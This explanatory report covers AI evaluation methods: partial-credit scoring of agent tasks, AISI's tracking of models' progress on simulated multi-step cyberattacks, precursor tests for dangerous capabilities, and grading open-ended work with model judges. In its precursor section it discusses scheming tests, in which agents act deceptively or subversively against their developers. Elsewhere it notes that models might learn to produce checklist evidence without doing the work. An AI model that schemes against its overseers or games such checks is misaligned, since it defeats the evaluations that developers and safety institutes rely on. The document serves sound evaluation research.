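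GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have nearly equal partial scores, but Opus 4.7 completed about six more tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the Claude Opus models' advantage to turning partial progress into finished work. Agents could probably finish more tasks by checking their work. The agents XLANG Lab analyzed devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing errors, which fits the earlier suggestion that error detection is a precursor of success on long tasks.

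A made-up case shows how far the two measures can diverge. Two agents attempt four tasks with ten checkpoints each.

| | Checkpoints reached | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 90% | 0% |
| Agent B | 10, 10, 4, 4 | 70% | 50% |

Agent A leaves four checkpoints unfinished across four tasks, and agent B leaves twelve across two. Suppose a person has to finish the work, and needs f minutes to understand what an agent has already done on each unfinished task and c minutes to complete each checkpoint. Agent A then leaves 4f + 4c minutes of work and agent B leaves 2f + 12c. Agent A saves the person more time if f is less than 4c, that is, if understanding an unfinished task takes less time than completing four checkpoints. If nobody is available to finish the work, only agent B has produced anything complete.

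### Progress over months and within a run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses partial scores to track a dangerous capability over time. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts an attack from beginning to end. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models on a 32-step range. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text that models process), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

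AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The partial score revealed progress in time, while a count of completed attacks would have stayed at zero as models advanced through about a third of the steps, giving the late warning that the earlier arithmetic on 20-step tasks predicts.

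Step counts are comparable only when the models have similar token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the larger budget, so comparing that figure with GPT-4o's 1.7 would overstate the improvement between the models.

Partial scores can also track progress within a single run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks and scored the work every 30 minutes. In 30 of the tasks, the agent must write a program that reproduces the behavior of an existing scientific or engineering program. The agent sees six example scenarios, and the benchmark tests its program on three others. A six-stage scale, called a ladder, gives credit for partial success.

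On these 30 tasks, the average score was 0.221 under pass/fail scoring and 0.653 on the ladder. Li and colleagues conclude that pass/fail scoring counts hours of useful progress as total failure. The agents clearly made progress, but its usefulness is harder to judge, because a program that reproduces only part of the original's behavior may not be able to replace it. Across all 77 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 0.69. It scored at least 0.95 on 37 tasks, including perfect scores on 33.

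The half-hourly scores show how much a ranking can depend on the time limit. With a limit of one hour instead of three, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. It needed fewer steps to solve a task than GPT-5.6 Sol, the second-best model overall, but took much longer on each step, so the shorter limit would have penalized it mainly for being slow.

### When unfinished work is worthless

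Partial credit can make useless work look half done. One of Comet's slide decks passed 59% of its checks, but Gill and colleagues describe it as practically unusable because its layout was so messy. The deck fully passed only 14% of its checkpoints, so this stricter partial measure better reflected its quality.

A checklist can also omit whatever makes the result fail. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, describe a sales analysis task in which the log of the agent's actions supported all nine checklist items, but the benchmark's own test rejected the saved file. Their method adds the failed test as a tenth item, which lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.9, still a high score for a rejected file.

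In some work, an incomplete or incorrect result is worse than none. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts per task. Each task has mandatory requirements, and failing any of them reduces the score to zero. In a task that required dividing $40,000 among three business partners, an agent paid out the right total but gave one partner $165 too much, so it scored zero. Rupawalla also audited nine tasks for approvals. In 41 attempts at these tasks, agents made payments that lacked approval or didn't match the approved amount, and all 41 scored zero. If the checkpoint that agent A always misses were mandatory, agent A's score would fall from 90% to zero and agent B would lead.

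But mandatory requirements remove most of the partial credit. Of the 1,600 attempts in Bank-World, only 130 (8%) received a score between zero and full marks. On one task, all 32 attempts by the four models scored zero, so the scores can't show whether any model came closer to completing it than the others. Rupawalla keeps the results for each criterion, which show what an agent did correctly before or after the disqualifying mistake. For example, agents made the right main decision in 574 of the 800 attempts that involved a single set of instructions, but left required actions incomplete in 173 of those.

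Whether to use mandatory requirements depends on what the score is for. A bank choosing an agent should give no credit for a payment made without permission. But AISI would lose its early warning if it scored every unfinished attack zero, because an unfinished attack is evidence of how close a model is to finishing one, even if it does no damage.

Partial scores can also help researchers tell whether a change to an agent had any effect. Qin and colleagues compared matched runs of an agent with and without written procedures for the task. In 879 pairs, both runs failed, so a success rate would show no difference between them. However, the checklist score was more than 0.10 higher with the procedures in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

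### Easy checkpoints, weights and fixed orders

Early checkpoints are often easier than later ones, so an agent can score fairly well before it reaches the hard part. The best run by any of the seven models on AISI's 32-step range completed 22 steps, or 69%. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, or 43%.

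Designers can run an agent that does nothing and discard any checkpoints it passes, since those require no work. They can also publish the pass rate for each checkpoint so that readers can see where agents stop. An easy first checkpoint is still useful if some models fail it. Khanal and colleagues order their subtasks from simplest to hardest so that the score reflects how far an agent got.

The weights may still be arbitrary. AISI's range looks 69% complete by steps and 43% complete by expert time, and both figures are correct. In the made-up example, suppose agent A always misses the tenth checkpoint and agent B misses it only on its two unfinished tasks. If the other nine checkpoints share the remaining weight equally, agent A has the higher partial score only if the tenth carries less than 5/14 (about 36%) of the total weight. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because splitting any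 part of a task into more checkpoints gives that part more weight. Designers can at least fix the weights before testing any models and report whether reasonable alternatives change the ranking.

A checklist that follows one expected route can penalize an agent that finds another. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) takes its checkpoints for ten security puzzles from published solutions. The checkpoints follow a fixed sequence, which is reasonable if each puzzle has only one solution, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues say theirs do. On more open tasks, designers can avoid the penalty by scoring the final state, as OSWorld 2.0 does, provided the checkpoints describe results that every good solution must reach.

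A fixed sequence can also leave later skills untested. Each of AISI's ranges is a sequential chain of steps. The second range includes industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck on the ordinary computer systems. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Separate tests that start later in the chain would help settle the question.

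AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A designer can't list the steps of an unplanned route in advance, so partial credit on such a range would have to depend on results that any successful route must produce.

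If a benchmark scores only the final state, an agent that completes most of a task and then overwrites its work may score the same as one that never started. Li and colleagues found 65 runs whose final score was more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles where later actions can undo earlier progress. Scoring the state at intervals reveals these losses without requiring the agent to follow a particular route.

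Partial scores may become less reliable if developers train models on them. Qin and colleagues warn that a checklist gives a model many small targets, and that the model could learn to produce evidence for an item without doing the work. A hidden test of the finished result makes this harder, which is another reason to keep measuring full completion.

Rupawalla publishes both the average score and the rate of full passes. On the single-instruction tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438) but fully passed fewer of its 200 attempts (77, or 38.5%, against 84, or 42.0%). Gemini's average was higher because it also earned partial scores on 28 attempts, while Opus earned them on only 4. With just 25 tasks, the uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap widely on both measures, so neither lead is secure.

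## How well precursor tests predict later capabilities

Frontier safety policies use precursor tests to get early warning of dangerous capabilities. However, a skill can be necessary for a capability and still be a poor predictor of when a model will acquire that capability. Researchers can check how well a precursor test predicts a capability by comparing its scores with the results of later tests of the capability itself. They have done this for scheming, for software engineering and for one simple ability in small language models, with very different results.

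### What a fair test of prediction requires

Suppose a company plans to start work on safeguards once a model scores 30% on a precursor test, and hopes to do so before any model scores 10% on a test of the dangerous capability. Each model then falls into one of four groups, depending on which of these two scores it has reached, if any.

| | Target score below 10% | Target score 10% or higher |
|---|---|---|
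| Precursor score below 30% | Correctly no alarm | Miss |
| Precursor score 30% or higher | False alarm, or early warning | Correct alarm |

The miss rate is the share of models with the target capability that did not trigger the alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of models without it that did. If the precursor is necessary for the target, a miss should occur only when the precursor test fails to bring out a skill that the model has. False alarms are less surprising, because a model can have a precursor and lack the target. Some false alarms are early warnings because the next model in the series reaches the target, and evaluators need dates to distinguish these from the rest. Dates also give the lead time, which is the interval between the alarm and the arrival of the capability. Without lead time, even an alarm that never misses is useless for preparation.

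The company should also fix the precursor test and both thresholds before it sees any target scores. Otherwise it could try a hundred pairs of thresholds and report the best one. It should check the rule on models that it did not use to choose the rule, and for a true forecast those models must be newer than the ones it did use. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, adds that the check must include enough cases where the capability never arrives. Howe caps false alarms at 5% and requires at least five such cases in both the fitting data and the test data. Howe adopted this minimum after a rule fitted with only one such case proved meaningless.

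A precursor test is worth running only if it predicts later capabilities better than forecasts that use no precursor. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predict benchmark scores from a model's release date. They first use the date to estimate the model's Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between pairs of responses, and then convert the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. To test the method, they fitted it to the oldest models in a set of 38, predicted the scores of the next group, added that group to the data and repeated this. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they used the date alone. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so this is weak evidence about longer forecasts.

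In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made a longer forecast, predicting that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. The benchmark has 500 real software problems, and an agent solves one if its repair passes hidden tests. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* appeared in February 2026. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. If nobody could solve those 82 without having seen the answers, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The forecast used only dates and public ratings and was off by about six points after a year, so it would be hard for a precursor test to beat.

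### Why correlation across models is weak evidence

Studies of prediction often report r, the correlation between models' scores on two tests, which is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line. More capable models tend to score higher on almost everything, so a vocabulary quiz could correlate strongly with a test of computer hacking without measuring a precursor to hacking. If general capability is the only link between two tests, their expected correlation is the product of their separate correlations with it. Two tests that each correlate with general capability at 0.95 should then correlate with each other at about 0.90.

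A partial correlation removes the shared influence. If the precursor and the target correlate at r with each other, and at a and b with general capability, the partial correlation is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a precursor test and a later capability each have a correlation of 0.95 with general capability, a correlation of 0.95 between them falls to 0.49 after controlling for general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) does a related check, calculating how closely each safety benchmark correlates with a general capability score. Anyone proposing a precursor test could publish the same figure for it.

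Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much the adjustment can matter. They compared up to 22 models' results on agent safety benchmarks with their success on customer service tasks. A combined score on two knowledge exams had a correlation of 0.60 with success on those tasks. After they adjusted for the exam score, none of the three safety benchmarks they could check had a detectable association with success. But with about 19 models, the study could reliably detect only associations of about 0.62 or more, so it may have missed weaker ones.

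Small samples can also show correlations that aren't real. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that did well on one safety benchmark tended to do badly on another (a rank correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Another correlation fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

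### Apollo Research's back-test

In May 2024, Apollo Research built tests for two suspected precursors of scheming: an agent's ability to reason about itself and its situation, and its ability to keep track of what someone else knows. Both skills resemble the early zones on Pistillo and Stix's path to scheming. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, which measure whether an agent with an assigned goal acts deceptively or subversively after discovering that its developers or users want something different.

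Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests. Each of 22 models attempted every task 100 times. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones.

Apollo Research tested whether the precursors could have warned of scheming by trying ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs had few misses, but often for trivial reasons, such as a scheming threshold as high as 0.85. The useful pairs would have been those with a precursor threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold, and misses were common among them. Models reached a given level of scheming while scoring below that level on its supposed precursors.

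If a precursor capability develops before the target capability, models should also score higher on the precursor than on the target. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions of the precursor tasks but not of the hard ones. Precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions had some predictive value, while the hard versions had none or were misleading. Apollo Research attributes this to the design of the hard tasks, which often depended on a single unexpected insight. Very capable models could score zero because they didn't think to check for something unusual, even if they could have reasoned about it once prompted.

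Precursor scores correlated with general capability at 0.816, while scheming scores correlated with it at only 0.412, which was not statistically significant. If general capability were the only link between precursor and scheming scores, their expected correlation would be 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34, which would explain about 11% of the variation in scheming scores. The precursor tests may therefore have worked reasonably well as tests of reasoning and still had little chance of predicting scheming scores.

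Apollo Research concludes that the precursors were clearly not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. It describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and says both sets of tests needed improvement. Apollo designed the precursor tests before the scheming tests, which is an important condition for this kind of comparison. It chose the thresholds afterwards, which should have made the precursors look better than they would have in practice. It did not measure lead time, because it compared scores rather than the dates on which successive models crossed a threshold. The result is a reason to back-test each skill on Pistillo's proposed standard list of precursors before any company has to act on it.

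### Short tests that track long tasks

Tests of software agents have produced much stronger correlations. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues (2025) proposed that an agent needs persistence, dexterity and adaptability to do long tasks reliably. They wrote programs that generate simple tasks to test each quality, then compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes. An adaptability task based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95, and three other tasks did so at more than 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps correlated strongly with many others that take hundreds.

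Brown and colleagues also used the small tasks to predict SWE-bench scores. The predictions were correct, but had wide error bars. A high correlation can still leave large errors. At r = 0.95, the typical error is √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, of the standard deviation of the scores being predicted. If agents' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions will typically be off by about 6 points even when the fitted line is exactly right. The correlation is also uncertain in a small sample. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.95 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.80 to 0.99.

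The results are preliminary and don't establish that adaptability is a precursor of software engineering. A more direct test would be to look for agents that do well on SWE-bench but badly on the adaptability task. If such agents exist, either adaptability is unnecessary or the small task doesn't measure it properly.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts agents' scores from short questions selected by calculation, without assuming which skills matter. The questions come from a pool of nearly 60,000 items in 19 non-agent benchmarks, which cover subjects such as planning, coding and visual puzzles. The study also uses the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks. To predict one model's score on a target benchmark, the researchers set that model aside and use the other 13.

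They first calculate, for each short item, the rank correlation between the 13 models' results on it and their average scores on the target. They then select two groups of items, which together contain 100. The first group has the strongest correlations, positive or negative, so it can include items that better agents tend to get wrong. For the second, they multiply the strength of the correlation by the item's leverage, which measures how much the item contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores.

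Song and colleagues then fit a regression for each group, which predicts the target score as a weighted sum,

predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x values summarize the model's results on the selected items. They average the two predictions, giving more weight to whichever group works better in validation. Because a target score based on a few hundred tasks contains some luck, they also redraw the target tasks at random many times and fit the weights to all the resulting averages. Finally, they predict the score of the model they set aside and repeat the whole procedure for each of the 14.

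Holding out a model is essential here because, with nearly 60,000 items and only 13 models, dozens of irrelevant items could correlate strongly with the target by chance. The table gives the results for held-out models. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools. SWE-bench Multimodal adds images to software problems, and SWT-Bench requires agents to write tests that expose bugs.

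| Target benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

The predictions cost less than 1% as much as running the agent benchmarks. *PACE* estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595. Song and colleagues found that running only a random sample of the target tasks cost about 100 times as much as their method for the same accuracy.

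SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table but also the lowest rank correlation, which can happen when the models' scores are close together. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the reported error and the ordinary correlation of 0.61 imply that always guessing the average score would have been wrong by no more than about 3 points. The method's error of 2.09 points therefore improves on that guess by at most about 1 point. Without the redrawing of target tasks, the rank correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.39.

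### Why the results differ

SWE-bench and the other agent benchmarks mostly measure what a system can do. The scheming tests also measure propensity, what a system tends to do when it has a choice. A model that could deceive its developers but doesn't try will score low, and a test of its reasoning can't predict that. Apollo Research gives this as one reason scheming scores followed general capability less closely, and thinks capability and propensity are becoming harder to separate in scheming tests.

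PACE's prediction task is also easier. Of its 14 models, 11 have at least one relative from the same developer in the set. When Song and colleagues hold out Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, the remaining data still includes Claude Opus 4.5. They acknowledge that errors may grow when a new model has a different design or training method. The procedure also requires target benchmark scores from a dozen models. A precursor test for a dangerous capability has to work before any model has that capability, when every target score is zero and there are no differences between models to fit.

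How researchers choose predictors also matters. Apollo Research started with skills that scheming seems to require, and had no scheming scores to guide the choice. PACE can use any items whose results correlate with scores on the target benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, it chose 65 items that test visual understanding and 34 that test information retrieval. The target tasks contain only text, but the visual puzzles separate leading models. PACE used few coding items, even though repairing software plainly requires coding, because most of the 13 models could already solve them.

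PACE is therefore a proxy test. Training a model on visual puzzles might raise its predicted score without making it better at software, and a model that scores low on the puzzles may still have the target capability. These weaknesses matter little when choosing which of several similar models to test in full, but both would affect a safety threshold.

Even an agent's performance on pieces of a task can be a poor predictor of its performance on the whole. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites the ChainSWE experiment, in which agents repaired a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. On APIFlow-Bench, by contrast, agents completed more chains than their results on separate pieces predicted. The paper proposes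 that researchers calculate an expected success rate from the pieces before running the full task, then report the natural logarithm of the ratio of expected to actual success. If the expected rate is 41% and the actual rate is 10%, the result is about 1.41. This shows that something makes the whole task harder than its parts, but finding the cause requires further experiments.

Brown's and Song's groups both predict SWE-bench results, which are an imperfect measure of useful work. METR (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on their ability. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or answers in training. Even if a small task predicted SWE-bench scores perfectly,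 its predictions would include these distortions.

### Forecasting a capability during training

Howe comes closest to meeting the conditions for a fair test, though only with very small models. The target ability is induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in a text. The precursor is a pattern in which part of the model attends to the token immediately before the current one. Unlike the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues studied, it appears before the ability. The test gives a warning when a measure of the precursor reaches 0.10.

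Howe trained 30 models with identical settings but different random starts, on an artificial language with repeated sequences. Another 15 models could not acquire induction, because their training text contained no repetition or they had one layer instead of two. In the 30 normal models, the order in which the alarm went off almost perfectly matched the order in which induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the run. It did not go off in any of the 15 models that could not acquire induction.

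Howe also tried an alarm based on the model's overall error in predicting text, using the best threshold chosen in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, so the two alarms look equally good by that measure. But its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the ability as it was emerging.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new models. It gave a 300-step range for when induction would appear, and induction appeared within that range in all 10 models of a different width and in 9 of 10 trained on a different language. The rule failed when the speed of training changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the gap between the alarm and induction 2.27 times as long. Howe found that induction usually appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded. A range based on this ratio was correct for all five models in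 another test with new settings.

Howe designed one language to fool the alarm. Looking back one token was useful in this language for reasons unrelated to induction, and the alarm went off falsely for all 10 models that could not learn induction. Requiring a slight improvement in copying repeated text at the same time removed the false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, suitably designed alarms produced no false alarms in 33 blocked models, which is still compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 9%.

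Dangerous capabilities in large models would be much harder to forecast this way. Researchers already knew which internal pattern comes before induction, but they don't know the equivalent for most capabilities of concern. A leading laboratory also trains its largest model once, while Howe could train dozens of copies and deliberately prevent some from learning induction. In the public Pythia and OLMo model families, the precursor appeared before induction, but each configuration had only one run, so Howe could not test forecasts of when induction would appear.

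### Measuring the target directly

Apollo Research recommends testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible, and trying to build such a test before settling for a precursor. A direct test doesn't require a theory about which skills are necessary, or evidence of how well it predicts something else. Direct testing can also begin before a model's training is finished. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) test base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They show a base model the first three steps of another model's attempt at a task and let it continue.

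This method detected progress that conventional benchmarks missed. In one phase of training, a model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 4.35 points while its average on conventional benchmarks rose by 0.09. Early results may still predict the finished model's performance poorly. Two of the base models in the study scored 34.2% and 37.7%, but their finished versions scored 49.4% and 74.0%. The finished models were tested under a different procedure, which may account for some of the change.

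A direct test may also reveal a capability too late for the developer to prepare. ARC Evals (2024), now METR, recommends a continuous measure with evenly spaced levels, so that developers can forecast progress and keep a safety margin below the dangerous level. Partial credit on a long task can partly provide such a measure, as it does for cyberattacks on AISI's simulated networks, but it can't help with an ability that appears suddenly.

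Long realistic tasks are also expensive to create and run, and comparing agents with people adds to the cost, which is why Brown and colleagues looked for short substitutes. Some direct tests would be unsafe. A complete test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would require someone to build one, so evaluators have to rely on simulations, harmless equivalents or precursors.

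A company in that position can set a low precursor threshold, accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses. This is reasonable if an alarm triggers only preparation. The back-test supports using easy versions of the precursor tasks for this purpose, because a capable model that scores zero on the hard version will stay below any threshold.

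## What makes a task open-ended and how its results are graded

A program can check the results of most of the tests described so far, for example by running repaired software against its tests, but it can't check the results of much professional and scientific work. Two good lawyers would write different briefs for the same client, and an engineer who has doubled a program's speed may be able to make it faster still. Open-ended tasks like these let a benchmark cover more of what people want from AI systems, but the designer needs another way to tell good results from bad ones.

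### Four meanings of "open-ended"

People use the term for four different properties of a task.

| Meaning | Example | Why a stored answer isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Many acceptable answers | Writing a research report | Good reports differ in content and emphasis |
| No upper limit on quality | Making a program faster | A new attempt may beat the best known one |
| An answer nobody yet knows | Solving an open problem in mathematics | There is no answer to store |
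| A goal the system must partly define | Running a café | Someone has to decide what counts as doing well |

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Whoever runs a café has to choose what to sell and how to weigh this month's profit against regular customers' goodwill, and instructions don't cover all of these choices in advance.

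A task can have one of these properties without the others. Speeding up a program has a precise goal because running time can be measured. An unsolved problem may have a single right answer that is easy to check once someone finds it. Nobody may know the factors of a particular huge number, but a computer can quickly check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Once somebody publishes the solution to an unsolved problem, the problem is no longer open, and later models may then see the solution in training.

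Long or difficult tasks are often closed. FrontierMath Tier 4's mathematics problems are extremely hard but have definite answers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on them. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI also describes, requires a system to write large software packages from scratch in a highly structured setting. A programmer could write such a package in many ways, but the required behavior is fixed. A short task can also be open-ended. Writing a headline takes a minute, and many different headlines would be acceptable.

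Designers can also make an open-ended task closed by how they score it. If a speed benchmark gives full marks for matching the speed of an expert's program, a system earns no extra credit for writing a faster one.

### Comparing two pieces of work

When a task has no stored answer, an expert can still compare two pieces of work and choose the better one. OpenAI's GDPval uses this method. According to a summary on labindex.pages.dev, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large US industries, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks call for finished products such as legal briefs, financial analyses and presentations. Graders compare the model's version of each product with a professional's version, the baseline, without knowing which is which.

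Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in OpenAI's original results. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports that graders rated 47.6% of the model's outputs as good as or better than the experts' work. This figure includes ties, so graders preferred the expert's version in the other 52.4% of comparisons. If 10% of the comparisons had been ties, the model would have won only 37.6%.

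To rank many models, evaluators can compare them with one another and convert the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two models have ratings A and B, the first should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a 200-point lead gives the stronger one about 76%.

GDPval-AA, a version of the GDPval benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses Elo ratings and replaces the expert graders with AI models. The models being tested work with a command line and a web browser, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. An earlier version had one judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led that version with a rating of 1428, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399. Under the Elo formula,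 GPT-5.2 would be expected to win 54% of comparisons between the two, so they were nearly level.

systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a later version that uses the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public and a panel of model judges. The scale sets the human experts' work at about 1,000. A model rated 1,200 would therefore be one whose work the model judges prefer to an expert's about three times in four. Human experts might not share that preference, so the rating alone can't establish that the model does better work than professionals.

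Paired comparison is quick and doesn't require anyone to define quality in advance. But it only shows which of two pieces of work a grader prefers. Both could be unusable, and the grader may prefer the more dangerous one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared models' popularity in blind comparisons of medical answers with their scores on accuracy and harmlessness. Some of the most preferred models had negative average scores on both and failed often, while models with much better safety scores ranked considerably lower. The models did not all answer the same cases, so the results don't establish which model is safest, but they show that preference can't substitute for a safety check.

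Graders also see only the product that the task requires. For example, one GDPval task concerns managing a federal grant. Hua and colleagues point out that the wider workflow would include getting the document signed off and archived, which the benchmark doesn't cover. They don't consider this a fault in the grading, because the task didn't require those steps, but it limits what anyone can conclude about a model's ability to manage grants.

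### Grading with a rubric

A rubric splits one overall judgment into many smaller ones, as the rubric trees described earlier do for partly finished work. For a research report, the difficulty is deciding what a good one must contain, since good reports differ from one another.

DeepResearch Bench II, which tests systems that search for sources and write long reports, takes its grading criteria from survey articles by experts. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) describes how software extracts facts and inferences from the articles, people clean up the results, and specialists in each field revise them. The criteria specify which facts a report must include and which inferences count as real analysis. The benchmark bars systems from using some of the original articles, so they have to reconstruct the content from other sources.

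Basing the rubric on an expert's article gives the designer detailed criteria without forcing every report into the same form. Graders can also identify specific facts that a report omits, which is more useful to a developer than learning only that the report lost a comparison with another. But a report earns credit only for points that the expert's article contains. If the rubric lists ten inferences, a report that makes eight of them and adds two better ones that the expert missed would score 8 out of 10, the same as a report that makes only those eight.

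Jing makes a related argument about reports in the humanities. A historical report whose citations are all real and support the sentences they are attached to could pass every check, even if its main claim about causes merely repeats another historian's view and ignores contrary evidence. Jing accepts that checks on facts and sources are necessary, and considers DeepResearch Bench II informative about what it checks, but argues that a high score does not prove a system can do original research, which may require changing the question or the standard of evidence.

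Rubrics can reward appearances too. Jing cites ReportLogic, a benchmark whose adversarial examples show that headings, numbering and labels such as "evidence" can make a report look better organized without better supporting its claims.

### Whether model judges agree with experts

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so designers increasingly use AI models to compare outputs or apply rubrics. The usual test of a model judge is how often it agrees with experts, but experts also disagree with one another. According to labindex.pages.dev, agreement between raters on GDPval is roughly 66–71%, which is a known weakness.

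Disagreement among experts limits how well even a perfect judge could do. Suppose one of two pieces of work really is better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

If two experts agree 70% of the time, q, the chance that each is right, is about 0.82, so a judge that was always right would match a given expert only about 82% of the time.

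In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied the task of judging proposals for AI safety research, on which experts barely agree. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 135 proposals from 45 prompts, then recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

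Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By the formula above, a perfect judge would have matched a given researcher about 62% of the time. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% among judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

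Baig and colleagues also analyzed the recorded discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful preparation could prevent many of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Better instructions won't remove those, because they are about the research itself.

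The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models scored as low as about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could plausibly have produced their results.

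Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Guessing would do better than that, so the model must have been applying a standard that the researchers rejected. Removing the prompt raised models' scores on these pairs by 17 points.

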